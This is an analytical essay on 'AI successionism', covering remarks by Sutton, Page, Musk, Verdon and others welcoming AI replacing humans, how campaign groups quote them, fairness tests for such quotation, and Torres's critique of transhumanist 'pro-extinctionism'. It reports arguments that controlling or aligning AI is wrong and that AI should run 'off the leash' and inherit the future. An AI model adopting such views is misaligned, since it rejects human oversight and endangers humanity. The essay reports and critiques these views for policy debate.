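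Suleyman's testimony is useful because he is well placed to know what his peers say in private. But he is describing other people's views, and in ControlAI's posts he doesn't name them. He also has a commercial reason to draw the contrast, because Microsoft competes with the companies whose attitudes he is criticising. And he is complaining about two different groups, successionists who want AI to replace us and careless people who just hope it won't. The careless group may well be larger.

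How much the rebuttal matters depends on how many people it takes to build a dangerous AI. Building a leading model now takes thousands of staff and billions of dollars, so one enthusiast would have to convince many colleagues and investors. If the cost falls far enough, a handful of willing people could do it. The rebuttal is therefore a better argument for controlling who can get the technology in future than for calling any particular company dangerous now.

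### Consent: a few people shouldn't decide for the species

This argument works even if the successionists are right about ethics:

1. Building AI that could replace humanity, or permanently take charge of it, is a decision about everyone's future.
2. Everyone therefore has a claim to some say in it.
3. A small number of people are making the decision without asking.
4. So they should stop until the public has agreed.

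Even if Shiller is right that artificial creatures would live far better lives than ours, that wouldn't entitle an AI company to create them without asking, just as the benefit of an operation doesn't entitle a surgeon to perform it on an unwilling patient. Sutton accepts at least part of this, since he says change should be voluntary. FLI applies this principle by making public buy-in a condition for lifting its proposed ban on superintelligence.

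Garrison Lovely's cover story for Jacobin, a socialist magazine, is probably the best-known use of successionist remarks in this argument. Its standfirst contains the warning that some of the world's richest men "may be deciding the fate of humanity right now". Lovely opens with Page, who he notes is worth about $120 billion, and goes on to Sutton. The order is effective, but it links Page's wealth to Sutton's blunt remarks. Sutton is a scientist, not one of the world's richest men, and Page hasn't publicly said anything as blunt as Sutton's line about "meat humans". Most of Lovely's argument, though, is about profit. He thinks companies want an obedient artificial worker that never takes a break or joins a union, and will run large risks to get one.

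Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, makes the consent argument without relying on successionists. In a Senate speech reported by Common Dreams, he asked whether Americans are comfortable with a few enormously wealthy men shaping humanity's future "without any democratic input or oversight". On 25 February 2026, according to the Congressional Record on govinfo, he told the Senate to ask who is pushing the AI revolution and who will benefit, and named Musk, Jeff Bezos, Larry Ellison, Mark Zuckerberg and Peter Thiel. His complaint is about the concentration of wealth and power, so it applies whether or not these men care about humanity.

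The most useful quotations for this argument don't come from successionists either. Torres quotes Sam Altman, who said that if he weren't involved he would be asking, "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes talking to someone who builds AI at one of the big companies. He expected an AI, hopefully a benevolent one, to rule humanity permanently. He said he didn't prefer this outcome, but he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived, and it was much better than everyone dying. Teslo was struck that he talked as if somebody else had already settled the matter. He isn't a successionist, because he doesn't want humans to lose control, but he is helping to bring about a future that he thinks humans won't control and that nobody has voted for.

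Quotations like these show that some of the people involved know how much they are deciding, but not that the public would decide differently. Torres writes that approximately 8.3 billion of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth don't want a superintelligence to take over. That is a rhetorical flourish and would need polling to support it.

The main dispute is over what to do while we wait for an answer. Nobody has consented to superintelligence, but people with diseases that AI might cure haven't consented to a pause either. Advocates of a pause reply that we can end a pause whenever we like but can't undo extinction. A pause is reversible for humanity as a whole, but not for someone who dies during it, so the argument is strongest when the chance of catastrophe is high and the pause is short.

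### Technical insufficiency: an owner may not want control

Many AI researchers hope that better engineering will solve the problem, through methods for giving AIs the right goals and for keeping them under human control. The successionist remarks suggest a limit to this:

1. These methods give an AI's owner the means to control it.
2. They don't make the owner want to.
3. Some owners might not want to, or might think it wrong.
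4. So even perfect methods wouldn't protect us unless somebody obliged owners to use them.

Safety methods protect people only if an AI's owner intends to use them that way. An owner could ignore the methods and let the AI pursue whatever goals it develops or, as in the case that worried Critch, use them to build an AI that obediently carries out a plan in which humans don't survive. More research would not help in either case, so advocates say that funding safety research is no substitute for regulation.

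Successionists do sometimes object to control itself. Vox's definition of the view, quoted in Torres (2026), *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, includes the belief that it is wrong even to align AIs with human values. Hanson similarly compares full alignment to slavery. According to a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Page argued that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds, and that we should leave them "off the leash" and let the best minds win. Page would be the ideal example because he has enough votes to matter and objects to control on principle, but the words are again someone else's summary of a private argument from about a decade ago.

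Campaigners can show that some people reject control of AI in principle, but they have much less evidence that anyone who owns a leading AI system does. Vox also says that most AI companies aim to align their AIs with human values. The premise about unwilling owners is therefore more a future risk than a known fact. Campaigners can also easily support it without quoting successionists, because safety work takes time and money, and an owner who is falling behind competitors may skip it while sincerely hoping that things go well.

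### The case for regulation without the motive argument

Airlines don't want their planes to crash, and governments regulate them anyway. The same reasoning applies to AI, and it needs no claim about what anyone wants:

1. Companies are trying to build AI that is more capable than humans.
2. Neither they nor anyone else knows how to keep such an AI reliably under control.
3. If they fail, the result could be the death of everyone, with no second attempt.
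4. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.
5. So governments should impose limits that bind all of them.

People dispute all of these premises, but the disputes are about engineering, probability and economics. Lovely cites a 2022 survey in which nearly half of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. If those researchers are anywhere near right, AI is dangerous enough to justify regulation even if its builders mean well.

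Sanders argued this way in the Senate on 1 December 2026. He called AI a product that "leading experts warn could potentially wipe out all of humanity" (Common Dreams, *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'*, 2026) and complained that Congress was allowing it without the most basic safeguards. He conceded that the experts' fears might be misplaced, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, 2026). When he does mention replacement, in *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, he describes a superintelligent AI taking humans' place in controlling the planet as something that might happen, not as something anybody is trying to achieve.

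Senator Sanders bases his case for a bill to ban superintelligence on promises he says AI companies have broken. In a press release, his office points out that Meta said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. According to the release, none of them has taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments. If that's right, it's better evidence for regulation than any remark about cosmic evolution, because the companies made the promises publicly, about the very decisions regulators would take over, and anyone can check whether they kept them.

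In 2026 the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström devoted an essay to successionists, *Those who welcome the end of the...*, which Torres cites as one of the pieces that brought the term into circulation. But when he called for an almost immediate halt that November, in *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026), he relied on a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, about how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. He thinks the work there has changed so much within twelve months that AIs may soon be able to build their successors without human researchers. That prospect would be just as alarming if everyone at Anthropic were devoted to humanity's survival.

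The motive argument is mainly useful for answering one common objection. Opponents of regulation can say that AI executives have every reason to be careful, because they and their children live here too. That is a decent argument about most people, but it doesn't apply to successionists. Motives also affect what sort of regulation would work. Governments might get a long way with voluntary standards and shared information if AI builders share our aims, but they would need inspections and penalties for builders who don't. Competition is already a strong reason for inspections and penalties, though, so even here the motive argument reinforces a conclusion that campaigners can reach without it.

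Quoting successionists also has a drawback. Campaigners rely heavily on warnings from AI executives, which are powerful because the executives are admitting something against their own commercial interest. It's awkward to ask the public to believe Musk's warnings about AI while also treating him as someone who wants what he warns about. The two are compatible, since a person can accurately predict something he would welcome, but that is hard to explain in a slogan.

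### How much campaign groups rely on successionist quotations

ControlAI keeps a long public page of quotations about AI risk. As it stood in June 2026, it had 100 quotations under 44 names, 43 people and one company. Sorted by what the speaker is doing, they divide like this:

| What the speaker is doing | Quotations |
|---|---|
| Warning of danger or urging caution | 90 |
| Predicting AI's progress or economic effects, stating a company's aim or describing the technology | 7 |
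| Accepting replacement | 2 |
| Forecasting replacement without approving of it | 1 |

A stricter reader might classify a few of the warnings differently. For example, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, says the underlying risk is "pretty high" but that he is optimistic about humanity dealing with it. Successionist remarks would still be a very small part of the page under any reasonable classification.

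The two speakers who accept replacement are Sutton and Barnett. Sutton says that we should prepare for the inevitable succession "but not fear" it, and Barnett says that if AIs took our place, moral value would "switch substrate, not vanish". Neither exactly welcomes it in these quotations, and ControlAI kept the part where Barnett says it would be bad for existing biological minds. The forecast is from the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach, who doubts that human minds would play an important role after a singularity. ControlAI quotes nothing from Page or the e/acc writers. Musk has eight entries, but none includes his bootloader remark, although he had posted the 2025 version of it more than a year earlier. Most are about danger, including his estimate of a 20% chance of annihilation.

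The page is a collection of admissions. One sentence appears four times, under Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever and Bill Gates, because all four signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Perhaps the most damaging line is Altman's from 2015, that AI will probably lead to the end of the world but there will be great companies in the meantime. The remark is relevant to his motives, since he expects to do business before the end comes, but it isn't successionist, because he doesn't say that the end of the world would be good.

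ControlAI's social media posts show a similar balance. Between 31 October and 13 November 2025, ControlAI published 24 different posts, not counting the one pinned to the top. Only the post about Suleyman's warning of people who want to replace our species concerns successionism. The rest are mostly about experts' warnings, new supporters in the British Parliament and the campaign to ban superintelligence. Two weeks is a small sample, but Suleyman's warning gave ControlAI an opportunity to post more about successionism during that time.

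PauseAI's campaign page *AI is not just coming for your job* does not mention successionists. Its only quotation from the industry is OpenAI's mission to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". PauseAI then warns that people are handing decisions about loans, bail and medical diagnoses to systems that no one fully understands, and cites scientists' warnings of extinction. It wants companies to prove to independent evaluators that their most dangerous systems are safe before they continue, a requirement that would apply whatever a company's leaders think of humanity.

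FLI's "Team Human" campaign comes closer to focusing on the replacement of humanity, but it too explains the threat largely through jobs. Individual writers, such as Lovely, Torres and Marcus, quote successionists the most. Their readers already follow the subject, while the campaign groups are trying to recruit people who may never have heard of Sutton but could lose their jobs to AI.

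## The charge that campaigners pick extreme voices and misread them

Critics of the campaigners can accept that Sutton told an audience not to resist succession, and that Verdon professed no allegiance to biological life, and still object that campaigners use such remarks to misrepresent the rest of the industry.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 50,000 people work on advanced AI and one in 500 of them is a successionist. That makes 100 successionists, enough for a campaigner to quote a new one every week for nearly two years. Every quotation would be genuine, but anyone who read them all would probably think the view was common, even though 99.8% of the field didn't hold it.

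### Nutpicking and the weak man

Nutpicking means presenting the most extreme members of a group as if they spoke for all of it. The word dates from August 2006, when the blogger Kevin Drum ran a contest to name the practice of searching open comment threads for a few cranks who would make liberals look crazy. A reader called BlueMan won. In Washington Monthly's *Nutpicking*, Drum called the practice lazy and self-refuting, because if a few anonymous commenters are the best evidence you can find, the craziness can't be very widespread.

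Sutton, a Turing Award winner, and Page, a co-founder of Google, are not anonymous commenters, so campaigners who quote them aren't nutpicking in Drum's original sense. His point about self-refutation still has some force, because writers who collect successionist remarks keep returning to the same few people, one of whom, Moravec, published his in the 1980s. If the view were common, these writers should find it easier to add new names. But people often keep unpopular opinions to themselves, so a short list doesn't show how many people hold the view.

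Philosophers have studied a related mistake. A straw man is an argument that your opponent never made, which you attack because it is easier to beat than the real one. Talisse and Aikin (2006), in *Two Forms of the Straw Man*, identified a second version, the "weak man", in which the bad argument is real but does not represent the other side's best case. *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) breaks the weak man into three steps: you select the weakest of your opponents' actual arguments, defeat it, and then draw a larger conclusion about them or their case. In one example, a critic of the local food movement argues that it saves very little fuel and declares the whole movement "loco". The critic may be completely right about the fuel, but the movement's supporters also argue that it keeps local farms in business.

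Attacking a weak argument isn't always a fallacy. In the paper's example, two people are discussing the case against gay marriage, and one laughs at a blogger for arguing that it would let him marry his box turtle. She has picked a very bad argument, but she doesn't suggest that other opponents reason like that. Attacking a weak argument becomes a fallacy when someone does it to end a discussion early or to make the other side look unworthy of a hearing. By this standard, campaigners can quote Sutton and say why he is wrong, but they would commit the fallacy if they quoted him to avoid answering someone with a different objection to regulation.

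Scott Alexander's *Weak Men Are Superweapons* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) explains why a weak man can do damage even if nobody claims that he is typical. People understand categories through central examples. Most of us picture something like a sparrow when we hear "bird", but people who had lived only among ostriches and emus would picture an ostrich and find a sparrow strange. Alexander's main example is the Westboro Baptist Church, a tiny group that pickets soldiers' funerals. Someone who hears about religion mainly through stories about Westboro comes to see the picketers as ordinary believers, and other believers then have to start every argument by explaining that they don't picket funerals. Alexander also thinks that people who have seen a bad argument defeated become more sceptical of better arguments for the same conclusion.

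An economist who thinks that licensing AI models would entrench the largest companies could run into both problems. If her audience has just heard a few lines from Sutton, she has to start by assuring them that she wants humans to survive, and some of them will already have decided what is wrong with people who oppose regulation.

### Unrepresentative speakers

When campaigners use successionist remarks, critics can object that the speaker isn't typical, that the remark didn't express a wish for AI to replace humanity, or that campaigners attribute the view to people who don't hold it.

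Few prominent people seem to have directly accused AI campaigners of quoting unrepresentative voices. The complaint is mostly implied, when people distance themselves from the remarks. When Garry Tan denied that e/acc was about replacing humans, he was in effect saying that its founders didn't speak for him. Sutton more directly accuses certain organisations of stoking fear of AI because they benefit from it, but his charge concerns their motives rather than their choice of quotations.

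People like Tan have grounds for complaint. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander quotes a Business Insider headline from around the turn of 2024, "Effective Accelerationists Don't Care If Humans Are Replaced By AI". The passage he reproduces from the story comes from a single e/acc website, but the unqualified headline covers Tan and everyone else who had put "e/acc" in a profile. A headline about e/acc's founders would have been easy to defend.

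### Forecasts and jokes presented as wishes

Sutton makes the complaint about forecasts on his own behalf, though he doesn't aim it at particular campaigners. After arguing that succession is inevitable, he told Patel that he was "just trying to be realistic about where we are" and was trying to ask how we should feel about it.

In answering that question, Sutton counts the shift from copying to design as the latest of four great stages in the universe, after stars, planets and life. Parents make new intelligent beings without understanding how intelligence works, but he thinks people will understand the minds they design and so be able to change them deliberately. He also sees AI as a success for science and the humanities, because people have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years.

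Sutton's contrast between blind copying and deliberate design fits today's AI badly. Engineers design the training process, but they don't directly program the abilities it produces and often can't explain them. Patel raised this point when he described AIs as "entities we don't fully understand". The contrast might hold for some future AI, but it isn't a reason to feel relaxed about the systems companies are building now.

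Sutton also argues that most people have no influence over who controls atom bombs or nation states, and would do better to work on their own lives and families than to try to steer the universe. He calls it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way you want, because other people want something different and the disagreement leads to conflict. But a company that builds a superintelligence also decides the future for everybody, probably more thoroughly than a government that tells it to wait. Many of the local goals Sutton recommends also depend on the global outcome, since a couple who want grandchildren need humans to still exist in fifty years.

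Sutton is right that his claim of inevitability is a forecast, and a campaigner who presented that claim alone as a wish would be misreading him. But he has also written that we should embrace the change, so the complaint of misreading does little to defend him. The complaint is much stronger for Musk's "bootloader" posts, because in the first he said he hoped it wouldn't happen. It also applies to Marcus's reading of the later "success condition" post as a plan.

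Alexander describes a subtler way to misread someone. He imagines scientists intercepting messages from an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious, but Alexander bets that even Page would want us to fight back. If so, Page and Musk may disagree less about whether humans matter than about what AIs will be like. Musk was imagining an attack, while Page, in Tegmark's account, was imagining that things would go well. This is a generous guess, and Page hasn't explained himself, but it fits Tegmark's account better than the idea that Page was looking forward to our extinction.

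Verdon can plead that he was joking in much of what he wrote as Beff Jezos, but he wasn't joking when he confirmed on Twitter that the consciousness e/acc wanted to preserve needn't be human, or when he defended that view on a podcast. In The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, he admits that his first announcement of e/acc was a bit of a "shitpost", meaning a deliberately silly or provocative one. A lot of his writing as Jezos reads that way. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes a message to rival AI builders that nobody should treat as a policy proposal: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us," followed by "We are not the same," the punchline of a well-known internet joke.

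The e/acc writers also have a serious answer to the charge that they want everyone dead. In their 2022 post on e/acc's principles, they write that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligence, meaning AI that is clever but feels nothing, because it would be at an evolutionary disadvantage against conscious minds. On this view, speeding up AI can't end in Alexander's galaxy of paperclips. So they do care what comes after us, and a campaigner who says otherwise is misrepresenting them. But they offer very little evidence that conscious minds would win, and even if they did, those minds needn't be human, so the argument doesn't promise that humanity would survive.

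Defenders can misread a remark too. *Don't Feed The Trolls* describes an "iron man", in which someone replaces a bad argument with a better one and so makes its critics look unfair. In one example, the television interviewer Lesley Stahl asked the Republican congressman Eric Cantor how his party's opposition to tax rises fitted with Ronald Reagan's record of raising taxes. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised them. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that tax rates fell over the whole of Reagan's presidency. Cantor hadn't made this much better argument, and attributing it to him made Stahl look dishonest even though her question was accurate. Someone who says that Sutton only wants us to adapt to new technology does the same, since Sutton stood by his view when a journalist brought up human extinction.

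### Opponents of regulation who don't share the view

Of the three complaints, this one matters most for policy, because campaigners quote successionists in order to win an argument about regulation. It is also the hardest to attach to a name. Opponents of regulation usually just defend their own reasons, and no prominent opponent seems to have publicly accused AI campaigners of pinning successionism on them. (Torres makes almost the opposite complaint, that talk of "successionists" lets other technologists off.)

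The complaint is still fair in some cases. An executive who predicts job losses, like the one Senator Hawley cited in his attack on transhumanism, might oppose Hawley's preferred rules simply because he thinks they would eliminate more jobs.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because some people want AI to succeed us and want governments to control how it happens. The clearest case is Faggella, who attaches conditions to a worthy successor and wants international coordination to stop the race. He has given the other side a platform to argue for regulation. In *Max Tegmark*, a podcast episode recorded at a side event of the 2025 AI summit in Paris, he interviewed FLI's co-founder about what it would take to govern AI that matches human abilities. His podcast is openly about how to "define and create a worthy successor", so he wasn't hiding his views to get the interview.

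In another episode, *Martin Rees*, Faggella talks to the cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society, who believes that humanity is just a stepping stone between Darwinian life and something new. The episode's subtitle is "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Quoting only the second half turns a conditional statement into an unconditional recommendation. Rees also co-founded a research centre at Cambridge that studies how to prevent human extinction, so he would be a poor example of a successionist who doesn't care about safety.

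### What campaigners can say in reply

The best defence of the campaigners is probably in Alexander's own essay. He imagines an atheist whom the Westboro Baptists harass by throwing bricks through his window and sending him threatening letters. When he asks for help, other religious people tell him to stop talking about Westboro because he is making them look bad. He replies that he isn't very interested in religion and just wants the bricks to stop. Alexander thinks that religious people shouldn't have to answer for Westboro, but that victims are entitled to complain about the people hurting them, however unusual those people are.

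Campaigners can reply that if a few people with the means to build a dangerous AI would be content for it to replace us, it doesn't help much that their colleagues disagree. But this defence only works when the people quoted have those means. Page and Musk have the money and the companies, while Sutton and Faggella mainly have arguments. A campaigner who relies on this defence has to show that the particular person quoted could do some harm.

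Prestige can count as a kind of power because it affects which ideas people take seriously. Reason reports that Andreessen once described the Beff Jezos account as a "patron saint of techno-optimism". The New Atlantis, which has since signed a pro-human declaration that FLI supports, lists others who took notice of e/acc, including Tan, co-founders of the software companies Notion and Intercom, and the science investor Jim O'Neill. Some of them added "e/acc" to their names online. Verdon therefore had prominent admirers, which answers Drum's objection about anonymous commenters, but they may not have read his posts on consciousness or agreed with them.

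Campaigners also point out that few opponents of regulation disown successionists, though they could if they didn't want to be associated with them. Their silence is weak evidence that they agree. Alexander opens his essay with an argument between two women about autism. One says that she hates people who frivolously diagnose themselves. The other, who had diagnosed herself after careful research, takes offence even though she wasn't the target, because she suspects that self-diagnosed people will be accepted or dismissed as a group. Technologists who think that campaigners are attacking the whole industry have the same reason to defend a successionist, or at least to keep quiet. The more broadly campaigners use the quotations, the less they can conclude when nobody disowns them. The answer to a narrow question is better evidence. When Ball asked Andreessen whether he thought Musk was right,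 Andreessen could have said no without conceding anything about regulation.

Finally, campaigners can say that they never claimed the view was common. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which more than 300 organisations have signed, warns that "an influential fringe even advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". The declaration calls successionists a fringe, so it would be unfair to accuse it of presenting them as typical. Its claim that they are influential needs separate evidence.

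The sentence also doesn't name anyone, so it looks like what *Don't Feed The Trolls* calls a "hollow man", an invented opponent introduced by a phrase like "some say". That charge would be unfair, because successionists do exist, but the drafters could have avoided it by naming one. They also put "altering" humanity next to "replacing" it. People who want brain implants are very different from people who would accept human extinction, and counting them together makes the fringe look larger.

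Campaigners also tend to drop hedges when they need a slogan. In FLI's press release for the declaration, Hardin (2026) quotes FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, on "Silicon Valley's reckless race-to-replace humans". Aguirre can defend the phrase, because the declaration uses "race to replace" mainly for AI that takes over from people as carers, companions and workers. But someone who reads only the press release will not know that, and will think all of Silicon Valley is trying to do what the declaration attributes to a fringe.

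### A test of fair use

Whether a particular use of a successionist remark is fair depends on the answers to four questions:

1. **Is the source accurate?** Readers should be able to find the speaker's own words in context, and campaigners should label hearsay and paraphrase.
2. **Is the view current?** People change their minds, and a line from 2015 may not describe what someone thinks now.
3. **Is the claim about how typical it is honest?** This includes what an audience will naturally assume if nobody tells them otherwise.
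4. **Does the conclusion follow?** A remark about the distant future doesn't show what someone thinks about a licensing bill, let alone what other opponents of the bill think.

Garrison Lovely's treatment of Sutton in *Jacobin* is a good example of careful use. Lovely could have relied on recorded talks, but he asked Sutton what he meant and printed the reply, which gave readers Sutton's considered view at the time. Anyone quoting the article today should add Sutton's later condition that change be voluntary. Lovely's inference is also sound, because his case is mainly about profit and doesn't depend on Sutton's remarks. He is less careful about whether Sutton is typical, since he puts him in a story about billionaires.

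The headline claim of the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) is that American voters reject the "race to replace". This carelessly attributes replacement to people who may not want it, though it doesn't quote any successionists. FLI asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two visions of AI. In one, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, and companies answer for the harm they cause. In the other, AI progresses quickly without heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and real-world testing, and markets decide what works. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%.

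The second vision doesn't mention replacing anyone. A voter could choose it because she thinks engineers catch more faults than regulators do, yet FLI would count her as a supporter of the race to replace humans. So the claim fails on inference. It also fails on typicality, because it describes fast, lightly regulated development in general as a race to replace people. FLI does well on accuracy, since it describes both options directly below the claim, where readers can see the mismatch. Near the top of the same page, it also reports the result fairly, saying that 80% of voters want humans in charge with strong oversight and 10% favour fast, lightly regulated development.

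## The objection that the label lets other technologists off

Émile P. Torres was attacking technologists who would let machines replace humanity well before the word "successionism" caught on. But on 6 October 2026, the day after Musk's "success condition" post, Torres called the term dangerously misleading because it covers too few people. Torres argues that critics who concentrate on Sutton and Page miss a larger group who also want something other than *Homo sapiens* to inherit the universe, and that many in this group strongly object to successionism.

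### Becoming the new species

Successionists expect independent machines to displace us, which Torres compares to an invasive species let loose on an island. Torres has in mind transhumanists who hope to become the new species themselves, with a superintelligence's help, and spread through the galaxy. They would be posthumans, beings that descend from humans or are made by them and have abilities far beyond ours, but they would have started out as people. Torres calls both views pro-extinctionist and expects their supporters to argue more and more openly about which kind of posthuman should replace us.

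Critics who look only for successionists would have to leave out the investor Peter Thiel, even though the other label covers him. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts an interview in which the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated for so long that Douthat remarked on it, and then said yes. He added that he wanted people to be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies.

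Torres calls this outlook TESCREAL, an acronym that Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined in 2023, according to ZNetwork. The letters stand for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropians look forward to limitless progress, singularitarians to superintelligence, and cosmists to the settling of space. Rationalists try to reason well, effective altruists try to do good efficiently, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes being an active member who held these beliefs from 2009 to 2019.

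In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes the beliefs grouped under the label as loosely connected and asks whether the term tells us anything. It covers both an effective altruist who pays for malaria nets and someone who wants to live inside a computer. Torres also defines a "TESCREAList" as anyone who accepts Silicon Valley's dominant worldview, with its posthuman future. All TESCREALists then want such a future by definition, but we can't assume that every effective altruist is a TESCREAList.

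Torres divides the pro-extinctionist programme into two steps:

1. Create or become a new posthuman species.
2. Replace humanity with it.

People who accept both steps hold what Torres calls the "replacement view". People who accept only the first hold the "coexistence view", in which posthumans run the world and ordinary humans go on living in it.

Many of these people say that preventing human extinction is their highest priority, but Torres thinks they mean something unusual by it. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions* presents Torres's distinction between "terminal" extinction, in which our species disappears, and "final" extinction, in which it disappears without leaving successors. A transhumanist can be desperate to avoid final extinction and not mind terminal extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, has written that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander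 our legacy", a line that Truthdig quotes. Torres concedes that Ord never says our species should then die out, and calls views like his "extinction neutralism". But Torres says that in practice neutralism is almost the same as wanting humanity to go extinct, which is true only if humans and their successors wouldn't coexist for long.

### Would posthumans keep humans around?

Torres's argument that it wouldn't last goes roughly like this:

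1. Posthumans would be far more capable than ordinary humans and would run the world.
2. Ordinary humans would then be no use to them in science, politics or the economy.
3. Humans would still consume land, energy and materials that posthumans could put to uses they thought better.
4. Nobody keeps something that is useless and in the way.
5. So ordinary humans would soon die out, even if the people who created the posthumans wanted them to survive.

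The fourth premise is the doubtful one, and Torres's own example counts against it. Torres says our survival would matter to posthumans about as much as the white rhino's matters to our economy. But people brought the southern white rhino back from fewer than a hundred animals around 1900 to more than 15,000, while they hunted the northern white rhino until, by 2018, only two females were left. Neither population was much use to anyone, so uselessness alone didn't decide what happened to them.

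The third premise gets weaker as posthumans gain more resources. Torres expects them to build Dyson swarms, fleets of solar collectors that would capture nearly all of the Sun's output. To leave Earth its sunlight, they would have to give up only about one part in two billion of that output, a far smaller share than people spend of their income on feeding wild birds. That doesn't guarantee they would leave it to us. In Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, Torres points out that we destroy ant colonies when we want to pave a road, though going round them wouldn't cost much.

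Torres borrows Shiller's point about resources but predicts that posthumans would have good reason to "euthanize" us. A posthuman who followed Shiller's advice would not do that, because Shiller rules out force.

It also matters whether the posthumans began as ordinary people. If they did, some of their parents and friends will have turned down the upgrade, and most of us don't see a retired parent as a waste of resources. Independent machines would have no such ties. So the difference between transformed humans and new machines, which Torres treats as a disagreement among extinctionists, could determine whether any ordinary humans survive. I wouldn't rely on those ties to last ten thousand years, though, because by then no living posthuman would have had a human parent.

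Torres's argument supports the claim that ordinary humans would live only as long as somebody more powerful let them, as in Musk's picture of AI treating us like chimpanzees in a nature reserve. It doesn't support Torres's stronger claim that lasting coexistence is "totally implausible", but many people would reject coexistence on those terms even if they expected to be treated kindly.

### What Altman, Amodei and Yudkowsky have said

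Torres says that Altman does not appear to be a successionist, but counts him in the wider group because Altman thinks we can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines. Altman has also signed up with a company called Nectome to have his brain digitised if he dies too soon. In a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, he called merging probably our best case. The alternative he gave was that humans would be a bootloader for digital intelligence and then fade away. So Torres is right that Altman accepts merging, but Altman recommended it as a way to keep humans from fading away, which makes him a poor example of someone who wants humanity replaced.

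The evidence about Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is weaker. In the passages that Torres quotes, Amodei writes that rapid medical progress could greatly lengthen our lives, that "there is a chance" we will learn to raise human intelligence or radically modify our biology, and that uploaded minds "might someday" help humanity transcend its physical limits. He adds that uploading carries risks. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, and relies instead on an inference about what posthumans would do once they existed. A month later, in November, Torres dropped Amodei's hedges and reported him as writing that superintelligence *will* let us do these things within three to eight years.

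Torres has much better evidence about Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. Truthdig quotes him telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he isn't concerned about being replaced by a better organism, but is concerned that the organism won't be better. He told Faggella that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off", but he also said that we don't face that trade-off.

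Torres may be too generous in presenting Yudkowsky as a pro-extinctionist but not a successionist. The beings in his hypothetical are superintelligences, and nothing in the quoted remark implies that they are transformed humans. He said that replacement could be acceptable under extreme conditions, and a campaigner would certainly quote the remark if Page had made it.

Torres is also unfair to Yudkowsky on another point. In the October essay, Torres describes him as comparing the continued existence of biological humans to deliberately having a disabled child. The longer quotation shows that he made the comparison, in harsher words, about new children, while wondering whether it would be ethical to have a human child once a transhuman one was possible. He says he can see the case for letting people already alive choose eternal youth and no brain upgrades. He then imagines clearing all the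 humans off the Earth and leaving it as a park. He had just described happy beings living in computers powered by the Sun, so he may have meant that everyone would leave rather than die. Torres's larger point still holds, because a species that stops having children dies out even if nobody is killed.

### Scott Alexander, Steven Pinker and "Plan A"

Torres added Scott Alexander to the list on 14 October, after a quarrel that began over something else. In September 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined to debate in person and argued that AI's dangers are real but that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. He also objected to treating intelligence as a single quantity that extends from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some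 problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument needed less than this. He argued that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He also listed occasions since 2019 when Pinker had doubted that the next models would improve much. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, answered at length on 23 November.

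The passage that caught Torres's attention set out Alexander's two visions of what to do. In one, called "Plan A", which he has helped to describe, scientists get the time and resources to make superintelligence safe, and humanity then goes ahead with confidence. In the other, we permanently ban AI smarter than humans, which he said would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

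Will Solfiac wrote on X that he found it "quite shocking" how many AI safety people preferred human disempowerment through an AI utopia to continued ordinary human progress. Torres went further and considered Alexander, like Yudkowsky, a pro-extinctionist. Plan A, from the scenario *AI 2040*, ends with humans willingly handing all power to virtuous superintelligences, according to Torres.

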